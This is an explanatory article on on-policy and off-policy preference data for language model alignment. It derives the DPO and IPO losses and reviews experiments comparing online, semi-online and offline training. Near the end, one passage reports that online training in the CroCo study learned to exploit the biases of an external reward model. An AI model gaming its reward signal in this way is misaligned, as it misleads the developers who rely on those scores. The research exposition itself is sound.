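# On-policy and off-policy preference data in language model alignment: is the source of the data or the learning dynamics to blame for training problems?

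## What makes preference data on-policy or off-policy?

Preference training teaches a language model through comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like it. Developers use this method because people can often judge two answers more easily than they can write a very good one. It is now a standard step in making chatbots helpful and safe.

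Preference data are on-policy or off-policy depending on where the two responses in each comparison came from. The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores. A policy is whatever chooses the actions, which in this case is the language model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. On-policy data are responses sampled from the current policy or a slightly older copy. Off-policy data are responses from people, other models, or a much older copy of the policy.

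### From fine-tuning to preference pairs

Developers usually start with a model that has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. They train it to imitate given responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then draw two responses to each prompt from the SFT model and ask people which is better. The prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ make a preference pair.

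Developers can use the preference pairs in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use the pairs to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The policy then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy towards higher scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the other method, DPO, which trains the policy on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

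Both routes normally assume the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. Every response has a hidden reward, and the chance that people prefer one response to another depends on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, each response has an even chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, that response is preferred 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO relies on this.

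The aim of training is a policy with high reward that stays near a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge, and β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and a policy without the penalty may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

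### The DPO loss and its gradient

The derivation of DPO takes four steps. First, solve the objective exactly. For a single prompt, dividing by −β turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{g(x,y)}\right], \qquad g(x,y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It does not sum to one, so divide it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y g(x,y)$. The correction adds only a term that does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, exactly when the two distributions coincide, and so the best policy is

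$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows with its reward. A reward one unit higher than another response's multiplies the odds between the two by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since the sum runs over every possible response. The second step goes around it by taking logarithms and solving for the reward. Write $\ell_\pi(x,y) = \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for the log-ratio of a policy to the reference. Then

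$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Third, put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both carry the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of the policy and the reference. The fourth step is ordinary maximum likelihood. Replace the unknown best policy with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, whose log-ratio is $\ell_\theta$, and make the recorded preferences as probable as possible:

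$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y)$ is the policy's implicit reward. With it, the gradient takes a compact form:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

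Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The term in $y_w$ pushes up the probability of the chosen response, and the term in $y_l$ pushes down the probability of the rejected response. Later work calls this downward push, which supervised fine-tuning lacks, the negative gradient.

The factor in front of the bracket is a weight between 0 and 1. It is large when the implicit rewards favor the rejected response and small when they strongly favor the chosen one. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half, regardless of who or what wrote the responses. With β = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.27 once the chosen response has gained 10 units of log-probability over the rejected one, relative to the reference. After a gain of 50 units, the weight is below 0.01 and the pair contributes almost nothing to the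 gradient. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely, provided the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. This effect is called likelihood displacement. Who wrote the responses affects the loss only through the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ over which it is averaged. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, note that the competing methods in theory all aim for the same optimal policy, but that reaching it would take full data coverage and infinite computation, neither of which is available in practice.

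Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a close relative, and it complicates that tidy picture. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, observed that when one response always wins, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite difference in reward to fit the data. DPO's optimum then gives the loser zero probability, however large β is. This is no exotic case: with only one or a few labels per pair, a response can easily look unbeaten in the data when its true chance of winning is 80%. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

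$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\ell_\theta(x,y_w) - \ell_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The gap now has a finite target, which is 5 when β = 0.1. The odds of the chosen response against the rejected one should therefore rise to about 150 times their value under the reference model and then stop rising.

IPO also has a closed-form optimum, $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(p^*(y\succ\mu\mid x)/\beta\big)$, where μ is the distribution that the dataset's responses came from and $p^*(y\succ\mu\mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from μ. Unlike the ideal DPO solution under a correct Bradley-Terry model, this optimum depends on μ, so the source of the responses changes the optimal policy as well as the course of training. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) builds on this formula because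 the sampling distribution and the reference policy appear separately in it, so one can vary either alone.

### Four choices behind one word

When researchers report that on-policy data did better, they have often changed several things at once, so it helps to consider each change separately.

Whether preference data is on-policy depends partly on who wrote the responses, and the two responses in a pair can come from different sources. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for stopping models that read images from describing things that are not there. Some of these methods use a correct answer as the chosen response and insert errors into it to make the rejected one, so the model's own mistakes never appear. Others have an expert correct the model's answer, so the rejected response is the model's own and the chosen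 one is partly the expert's. One method samples both responses from the model and has a stronger model pick the better one. All three approaches produce preference pairs for DPO, but the term "off-policy" is too coarse to describe how they differ.

Preference data also differs in who labelled the responses, and when. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran online and offline IPO with an identical loss and the same set of hyperparameters, so that only the sampling differed. (They write the target gap as β/2 rather than the 1/(2β) used above; their β is the inverse of the one above, so the loss is the same.) The offline version took its responses from a fixed dataset, and the online version took them from the current policy. Because people cannot label new responses as fast as training produces them, the researchers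 used a preference model, already fitted to the same pairs that the offline version used. Tajwar and colleagues even class PPO with a learned reward model as a form of offline reinforcement learning, because the policy is trained against a fixed model of human judgement and receives no new judgements from humans.

Training methods also differ in how often they collect new responses and labels. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, regardless of where the responses came from. Online training samples new responses as it proceeds. Iterative training lies between them. It samples a batch from the current model, labels it, runs DPO on it as if it were a fixed dataset, and repeats the process with the improved model. Offline and off-policy are therefore different properties. Rafailov and colleagues describe a DPO pipeline that samples both responses from the reference policy before training begins,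 so training is offline but the data are on-policy at the first step. They add that in practice one would rather reuse public preference datasets, in which case how closely the data match the policy depends on which model the dataset's makers sampled.

Finally, developers may keep one reference policy throughout training or periodically replace it with a newer copy of the model. The penalty measures distance from the current reference, so a policy that must stay close to each reference can still end up far from the first one. Iterative DPO often updates the reference and the data together, in which case we cannot attribute any gain to fresh responses alone.

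The table shows these choices for five common methods. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to one prompt and scores each against the group's average. GRPO and PPO use scores instead of pairs, so "label" in their rows means a score. The entries describe the usual form of each method, but individual projects vary.

| Method | Author of the responses | Labeller, and time of labelling | Renewal of responses and labels | Reference policy |
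|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | SFT model, other models or people | People or a judge model, before training | None | Fixed |
| Iterative DPO | Latest policy, at the start of each round | Reward model or judge model, between rounds | Once per round | Often the latest policy, renewed each round |
| Online DPO | Current policy | Reward model or judge model, during training | Every batch or nearly so | Usually fixed |
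| PPO | Current policy | Reward model fitted beforehand, during training | Every few updates | Usually the SFT model, fixed |
| GRPO | Current policy, several responses per prompt | Reward model or automatic checker, during training | Every few updates | Fixed, renewed or absent, depending on the version |

Offline DPO and PPO differ in nearly every column of the table, and also in their loss functions. Comparing offline with online DPO is a cleaner test because both use the same loss, though the labeller usually changes along with the source of the responses.

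### A matter of degree

In the strict reinforcement learning sense, a response is on-policy only if the current version of the model generated it, so it stops being on-policy after the next update. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, meets this definition because it samples a response, uses it for one update and discards it. PPO may use the same response for several updates. Tajwar and colleagues still count PPO as on-policy, noting that it filters out responses whose probability under the current policy has moved too far from their probability when they were sampled.

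Small changes to the policy add up quickly because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (word-pieces). If an update raises the probability of each token by 1%, a 200-token response becomes about seven times as probable. Methods can therefore be ordered by the age of their data. REINFORCE uses the freshest data, followed by PPO, online DPO, and iterative DPO, where responses may be a full round old. Next is offline DPO with samples from the SFT model, which grow staler until the run ends. Last are responses that did not come from any version of the policy. The cutoff for "on-policy" in this ordering is a convention. Including data from a copy that is "only slightly older" leaves the cutoff vague, but no sharper one would be natural.

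Some authors use "on-policy" in a different sense. Yang and colleagues start from the strict definition but relax it, arguing that fine-tuning does not change a language model's sampling probabilities very much. They call a response on-policy if its probability under the reference policy exceeds a small threshold, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) > \epsilon$, where $x$ includes the image. The response only has to be one the model could plausibly have written, so a response from GPT-4V or a human expert can qualify.

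Under this definition, fine-tuning the reference model can also make existing data on-policy. Yang and colleagues have GPT-4V correct the model's answers with minimal changes, fine-tune the model on the corrected and ground-truth answers, and then start DPO with the fine-tuned model as the reference. The corrections now have a reasonable probability under the reference and so count as on-policy, even though GPT-4V wrote the changed sentences. Rafailov and colleagues had proposed a similar method for public datasets whose source model is unavailable, in which the model is first fine-tuned on the chosen responses and then used as the reference. Both methods fit the policy to the data, and there is no reason to assume that this affects training in the same way as sampling new responses from the policy.

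A fixed threshold ε would also exclude most long responses, including the model's own, unless one adjusts it for length. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a total probability of about $10^{-60}$, though the model may well have produced it. The definition is clear enough as a statement of the idea, but it needs more work before one can use it to test a dataset.

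Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) still use the looser sense in *P²-DPO*, another method for reducing hallucination. They describe their pairs as on-policy by definition because the model generates all of them. But in one of their two kinds of pair, the model generates the chosen response from the image together with an enlarged crop and a specially written prompt, and the rejected response from an image with the important region partly erased. Neither response is sampled from the model given the original image and prompt, so these pairs are off-policy by the strict definition.

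### The dispute

On-policy sampling is also easy to confuse with a negative gradient, which lowers the probability of some responses and often accompanies it. Tajwar and colleagues classify methods by whether they have each of these features. PPO has both, since it samples from the current policy and lowers the probability of responses that score below the norm. Offline DPO has a negative gradient but no fresh samples. ReST, which repeatedly samples from the policy and fine-tunes on the best results, has fresh samples but no negative gradient, and plain fine-tuning on the chosen responses has neither. If PPO beats offline DPO, the mere presence of a negative gradient doesn't explain the difference, because both methods have one. But PPO applies it to responses the policy has just produced, while DPO applies it to responses in the dataset, which may be text that the policy would almost never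 write.

Many studies find that on-policy data work better, but researchers disagree about why. Lambert mentions both of the main explanations in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. One is that the problem comes from the source of the data, because completions from older or different models give the current model too little information about the responses it would produce. The other is that the problem comes from the update, which widens the margin between two responses without controlling where the probability goes. On this view, most of the probability can go to a response that was already likely (the squeezing effect), so fresh samples reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

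## Do models learn better from their own responses?

In most controlled comparisons, a model that trains on fresh samples of its own responses (online) ends up better than one that trains on a fixed dataset (offline), sometimes by a wide margin. This is surprising because the online model often has no new information about what people want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system that tries new actions receives true rewards for them, so it learns things it could not learn from a fixed dataset. In preference training, the online model usually gets its feedback from a preference model, which developers often fit to the same pairs that the offline model trains on.

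### The same loss with two sources of responses

In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain this gap by comparing online and offline IPO. The policies had 770 million parameters, and the prompts came from four public datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and Chat Arena, where users compare the answers of two chatbots.

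The researchers replaced human judges with an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model trained on the original labels. They used it to relabel every pair and treated its labels as the truth. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. The online policy trained on its own new responses, with a smaller "proxy" preference model, fitted to the same pairs, labelling them. After training, the golden model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. The opponent was strong because it had trained online with labels from the golden model.

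Final win rates alone would make a poor comparison because the two methods may move different distances from the SFT model. Tang and colleagues therefore plotted win rate against KL divergence from that model, which they treated as a budget. For both methods, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The fall is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Past some point, further training improved the policy's fit to an imperfect proxy or a finite dataset but made its responses worse.

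At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. The researchers tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline runs but only one setting for the online runs, so the tuning, if anything, favoured the offline policies.

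### Replaying the online run's data

One possible explanation is coverage. An online policy changes as it trains, so it may produce a wider variety of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every batch from the online run, along with the proxy's labels. Offline training on these batches in their original order should repeat the online run, since the same starting model takes the same steps. They confirmed this, up to small numerical differences in the hardware, then shuffled the batches and trained again.

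The shuffled data contained the same prompts, responses and labels, but most of the online advantage disappeared. On three of the datasets, the results were little better than those of ordinary offline training. On Chat Arena, however, training on the shuffled data came close to the online result. Coverage, meaning which responses appear in the dataset, therefore cannot fully explain the online advantage.

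It is less clear what the missing part is. Shuffling the data also changes how far each response is from the policy that learns from it. In a single pass over a fully shuffled run of 4,000 steps, a batch arrives on average about 1,300 steps away from the point at which the policy produced it. About half the batches arrive too late, after the policy has changed, and half arrive too early, when the policy would hardly ever write such responses. The shuffling test therefore fits two explanations. The model may need comparisons between responses that it would give now, because other comparisons contain little information about its current mistakes. Or the comparisons may be informative enough, but the update does something harmful when the responses are improbable under the current policy.

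Tang and colleagues also varied how much they shuffled the data. Performance stayed about the same with mild shuffling and fell only when the order was disturbed more thoroughly. Responses from a slightly older or newer policy therefore worked about as well as responses from the current one.

Shuffling also moves some of the weak responses from early in the online run to the end of training, where they might undo earlier progress. If low quality were the problem, offline training on good responses should fix it. To test this, the researchers sampled both responses in each pair from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and labelled them with the golden model. They then trained a new policy offline on these pairs for 20,000 steps. It improved only slightly on the SFT model, and its win rate stayed low.

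Tang and colleagues regard this as a failure of the existing theory, which they take to predict that the trained policy will improve on the policy that wrote the data. That reading is a little too strong, because IPO's ideal solution need not beat the data-writing policy. It maximizes the chance of doing so minus a penalty for leaving the SFT model, and a strong penalty can prevent the improvement. Still, one would expect much more progress than they found. They conjecture that the theory fails because it assumes that every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data, whereas a well-trained policy produces only a narrow range of responses.

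### Better judges, other losses and larger models

Preference models might also be better judges than policies. A policy trained with IPO or DPO can act as a judge by picking the response with the higher implicit reward. On the training pairs, the proxy preference models agreed with the golden model about 70% to 90% of the time, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. The proxies were also clearly more accurate on the new responses from the online run, although their accuracy declined as the online policy moved away from the proxies' training data. Tang and colleagues suggest that a preference model has an easier task because it reads both responses together and outputs a single number, while a policy must express its preference through the probabilities of two whole texts.

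But among the offline policies, accuracy at judging pairs of responses had little correlation with win rate. The online policies scored slightly below 50% on the fixed pairs, about the same as guessing, yet they wrote better responses than the offline policies. None of the policies could judge pairs of their own samples significantly better than chance. Training a policy to classify a fixed dataset more accurately is therefore unlikely to close the gap. Training on more accurate labels might still help, because the accuracy of those labels is separate from the policy's own accuracy as a judge.

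To test whether the contrastive loss was at fault, the researchers replaced IPO with Best-of-2, which is supervised fine-tuning on the better of two samples. This loss raises the probability of the winning response and does not use the losing one. Online training still beat ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena. But offline training on the shuffled online data now matched the online run quite well.

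With IPO, the order of the replayed data mattered a great deal, but without a negative gradient it hardly mattered. Stale responses may therefore do most of their harm when the loss lowers the probability of some of them, as one would expect if the learning dynamics were part of the problem. The evidence is only suggestive, because the match holds over the range of KL divergence that Best-of-2 training reached. If the policy did not move far, its data never became very stale. The ordinary offline dataset also remained worse than the replayed one, so the source of the responses mattered even without a negative gradient.

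Model size explained less of the gap between online and offline training. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, keeping the same proxy. On two of the three tasks, training on the shuffled online data came much closer to the online result as the policy grew. Ordinary offline training caught up more slowly, and it is unclear from these results whether it would ever catch up completely. As models grow, the order of the training data seems to matter less and the choice of responses in it seems to matter more.

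### What made a fixed dataset better

Finally, the researchers looked for a fixed dataset that worked well. They paired responses from the SFT model and from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 steps, and the golden model labeled every pair. Responses from the 800-step and 4,000-step policies differed greatly in quality, but pairing them didn't help. Pairing the SFT model's responses with those of the 800-step policy worked much better. The original dataset was also hard to beat. The SFT model had trained on both responses in each of that dataset's pairs, so they resembled its own. In all the better datasets, at least one response in each pair was close to what the starting policy would write.

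Tang and colleagues conclude that data should be on-policy at least at the start of training, since this allows one solid step of improvement over the SFT model. The result could also depend on where the losing responses come from. When an SFT response is paired with one from a better policy, the SFT response will usually lose, so the negative gradient mostly falls on text that the model is likely to produce. When the 800-step policy is paired with the 4,000-step policy, the loser is usually a response that the SFT model would rarely write. The experiment didn't vary the source of the winner and the loser separately, so it doesn't show which of them needs to be close to the starting policy.

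All these results come from small models of an older type and a simulated judge. Tang and colleagues warn that the strongest models might behave differently.

### Separating fresh samples from the negative gradient

Tajwar and colleagues studied the same question in 2024 by varying fresh sampling and the negative gradient separately. They also varied whether the reference policy produces the best responses often or rarely.

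The simplest experiment used a bandit problem, in which a system makes one choice and receives one reward. Each response was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The researchers knew the reward exactly, so reward-model errors could not affect the results. They fixed the total number of samples and varied how often the policy drew new ones. The policy learned faster and reached a higher reward when small batches were drawn often from its latest version than when large batches were drawn rarely. The difference was much smaller when the highest rewards went to responses that the reference policy was already likely to produce.

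They then trained language models on artificial tasks in which the reward depended only on the length of the response. In the first task, shorter was always better. In the second, the best length was 203, the average in the dataset, so the reference policy was already near the target. The third also rewarded short responses, but they truncated 95% of the responses in the preference data, so the data differed sharply from what the reference policy would write. The online methods used a reward model fitted to the preference pairs. The table gives the results, with PPO as the example of fresh sampling. The column on the negative gradient compares offline DPO with fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone.

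| Task | Fresher samples | Negative gradient, offline | Both together (online DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short responses | Faster learning and shorter responses | DPO much better | Best method |
| Average length | Little difference | About equal | All methods about equal |
| Short responses, skewed data | Faster learning, with larger gaps than in the first task | DPO much better | Best method |

The pattern also held for real preference data. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model reached a higher reward when its samples were fresher, whether it was trained with REINFORCE or with a method that has no negative gradient. In offline training, DPO outperformed fine-tuning on the chosen responses, both on AlpacaFarm and with Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a larger dataset with responses from several strong models.

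Samples also become stale as training reuses them, and the algorithms differed in how well they tolerated this. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. Repeated fine-tuning on the best of several samples did better with a second pass, but worse with too many. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's filter for stale responses. Fine-tuning has no such filter and keeps moving the policy back towards the older version that wrote the samples.

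Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples and a negative gradient were complementary. For online DPO, they sampled several responses from the current policy, ranked them with the reward model, and paired higher-scoring responses with lower-scoring ones. Where the best responses were rare, online DPO did better than offline DPO, which lacked fresh samples, and better than online fine-tuning, which lacked a negative gradient. It also beat PPO on these tasks, although PPO has both features. They explain that sampling determines which responses the model can learn about, while the contrastive loss provides a stronger and less noisy signal from each batch.

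Neither feature was needed when the reference policy already gave high probability to the best responses and the preference data covered them. Offline fine-tuning on good responses then did about as well as the other methods. This helps explain why published comparisons disagree, because two teams may use the same algorithms on tasks that require very different amounts of change to the policy. Tajwar and colleagues think most real preference tasks require a lot of change, since people tend to prefer longer responses than a reference policy usually produces.

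### The mode-seeking argument

On-policy sampling and a negative gradient help in the same situations, even though they seem very different. Tajwar and colleagues argue that this is because both make training mode-seeking, which means that it quickly concentrates probability on a few good responses instead of spreading it over all of them.

The argument depends on the KL divergence being asymmetric. Let $p$ be the current policy's distribution over responses to one prompt and $q$ the ideal policy's distribution. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, averages over responses that the current policy produces. Maximizing reward with a KL penalty means minimizing this divergence, as in the first step of the DPO derivation. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, averages over responses from the ideal policy, and fine-tuning on good responses minimizes a version of it.

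Suppose that each response has its own independent parameter, which sets its probability relative to the others. One gradient step with learning rate η then changes the log-probabilities as follows, where $c$ and $c'$ are the same for every response:

$$\text{forward:}\quad \Delta\log p(y) = \eta\,\big[q(y)-p(y)\big] + c$$

$$\text{reverse:}\quad \Delta\log p(y) = \eta\,p(y)\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right] + c'$$

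To see the difference, suppose there are two equally good responses, one common under the current policy and one rare, and a bad response that is very common. The last two columns give the change for each response, divided by η and omitting constants.

| Response | Current probability | Ideal probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, common | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 | +0.42 |
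| Good, rare | 0.05 | 0.45 | +0.40 | +0.16 |
| Bad, very common | 0.65 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.58 |

Both objectives lower the probability of the bad response by about the same amount. The forward divergence mainly raises the probability of the rare good response, which is furthest below its target, while the reverse divergence mainly raises that of the good response the policy already gives often. With enough training, both would reach the same ideal distribution in this simple setting. But developers usually stop training earlier, when a mode-seeking objective like the reverse divergence may have put much more probability on at least one good response.

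Offline DPO and IPO do not minimize the reverse divergence, so the argument needs another step to cover them. Tajwar and colleagues argue that when a negative gradient lowers the probability of a rejected response, the freed probability goes disproportionately to whatever was already likely under the policy. They also prove that, for a suitable choice of pairs, adding a negative gradient widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses faster than fine-tuning alone. However, the proof guarantees only that such pairs exist, and a real dataset may not consist of them.

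The same mechanism moves probability to the model's current most likely response, which improves the policy if that response is good but makes it worse if it is bad. The harmful case is called the squeezing effect, and the dynamics explanation is that this effect causes the training problems.

The experiments are also in some tension with the argument. In the reverse update, the factor $p(y)$ multiplies everything, so a response that the policy almost never gives receives almost no push. Yet fresh sampling helped most when the best responses were rare. The length tasks probably made this possible because they allowed gradual progress. A policy that writes long answers can sample some slightly shorter ones, learn from them, and then sample shorter ones still. Without such intermediate steps, a policy that learned only from its own samples might never find the best response.

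### From offline to online by degrees

The 2024 experiments mostly used models of modest size. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. They controlled how up to date the responses were with $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that generates them. Online training has $s = 1$. Offline training never refreshes the copy, so all of its responses come from the model as it was before training. They call anything in between semi-online.

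This design removes two confounds in earlier work. The offline data are the model's own older responses, so a difference in results can't be due to another author's style. Every version also uses the same labelling method. For maths problems, a program checks each final answer against the known solution, and for ordinary user requests, a separate reward model scores the responses. DPO then trains on a correct and an incorrect answer for each maths problem, and on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for each user request.

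The table shows the main results. The three maths columns give the percentage of problems solved. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure how well a model follows instructions. The AlpacaEval figures are length-corrected win rates. GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o judged ArenaHard. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
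|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

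Offline DPO achieved roughly half of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and on AlpacaEval. The AMC23 scores are too noisy to show much, with standard errors of four to seven points, but the gap between offline and online training is clear in the other columns. Online DPO and GRPO did about equally well, although their losses are quite different. In this experiment, the choice between the two losses mattered less than whether the responses were regenerated at all during training.

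In maths, semi-online training caused no measurable loss in performance when the model refreshed its samples only once every 100 updates. On user requests, refreshing every five updates gave nearly the same results as refreshing after every update. At ten updates, AlpacaEval was still close to the online result, but ArenaHard fell from 50.4 to 43.0, more than the reported uncertainty would explain. At 100 updates, training on user requests was too unstable to use. The model went through all 1,000 prompts in that training set every 32 updates, so 100 updates meant about three full passes over old responses.

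In some runs, the researchers updated the reference policy along with the generating copy, so fresh responses may not explain all of the improvement in those runs. In online maths training, a fixed reference made the model more likely to collapse into very short responses. Fresh sampling also changes which maths problems contribute to training, since a problem gives no pair if all the sampled answers are right or all are wrong. As the model improves, it can start to learn from problems that were once too hard.

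Some developers add a term to DPO that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, to stop it from falling during training. Lanchantin and colleagues tried this in their online and semi-online maths runs and saw no benefit, which they attribute to the chosen responses losing little probability even without the term. This would fit the dynamics explanation, in which fresh samples make the updates more stable, but they used only one starting model.

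### Evidence from 2026

More recent work generally finds the same gap. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) report in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that on-policy DPO beat off-policy DPO and kept improving from round to round. They attribute this to the growing coverage of the policy's samples. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) found in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that iterative DPO beat offline DPO with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Both methods began with the same preference pairs and used the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size.

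Zhang and colleagues dispute the usual explanation. They accept that learning from one's own responses is probably part of iterative DPO's advantage, but argue that another important part is its separate preference model, which offline DPO lacks. In their tests, a separate preference model estimated the true preference probabilities better than a DPO policy did, and judged new responses more accurately, even though both started from the same SFT model. They then improved offline training by giving the policy both the winning response and the preference model's estimate of how likely it was to win. This method performed about as well as iterative DPO, took about 42% less training time and needed no new responses.

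This seriously challenges the claim that only fresh responses can close the gap, but it doesn't fit every result. In the replay experiment by Tang and colleagues, a separate preference model had labelled all of the shuffled data, and most of the online advantage still disappeared. Those labels recorded only the winner, so the estimated probabilities may make the difference. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same labeller for offline and online training, with an exact answer checker in the maths runs, and still found a gap. A separate preference model can therefore explain some of the advantage in some comparisons, but not the advantage of newer responses when the labeller stays the same.

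One exception to the general pattern is *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages. It found that offline DPO improved EuroLLM-9B by about 0.6 points on Danish tasks, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. *CroCo* attributes this to online training learning to exploit the biases of an external reward model. But Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external reward model on user requests and got the opposite result, so using one is not enough by itself to undermine online training.

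Model size may also matter. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared training methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, a version of online GRPO did slightly worse than the best offline methods and used 46 times as much compute. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it solved 58.0% of the problems, against 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and about 49.8% for offline DPO. The proposed reason is that the larger model produces enough correct solutions to learn from its own attempts. This makes sense, because a model can learn little from its own responses if nearly all of them are wrong. However, the methods also use different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on fresh responses.

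### How fresh the responses need to be

Results differ widely on how much older samples hurt learning. In the length tasks of Tajwar and colleagues, PPO learned more slowly when it drew new samples every four updates instead of every update. Lanchantin and colleagues found no loss in maths even with 100 updates between refreshes. Part of the difference may be that older samples affect the speed of learning more than the final quality. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), which limited the age of training samples, found that older samples slowed the early part of learning, but a run may recover if it continues for long enough.

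The number of updates is also a crude measure of how stale the data is. A hundred small updates may change a policy less than ten large ones, and the change in the probabilities of the sampled responses presumably matters more than the update count. A refresh interval that is safe for one learning rate, dataset and loss may therefore be unsafe for another.

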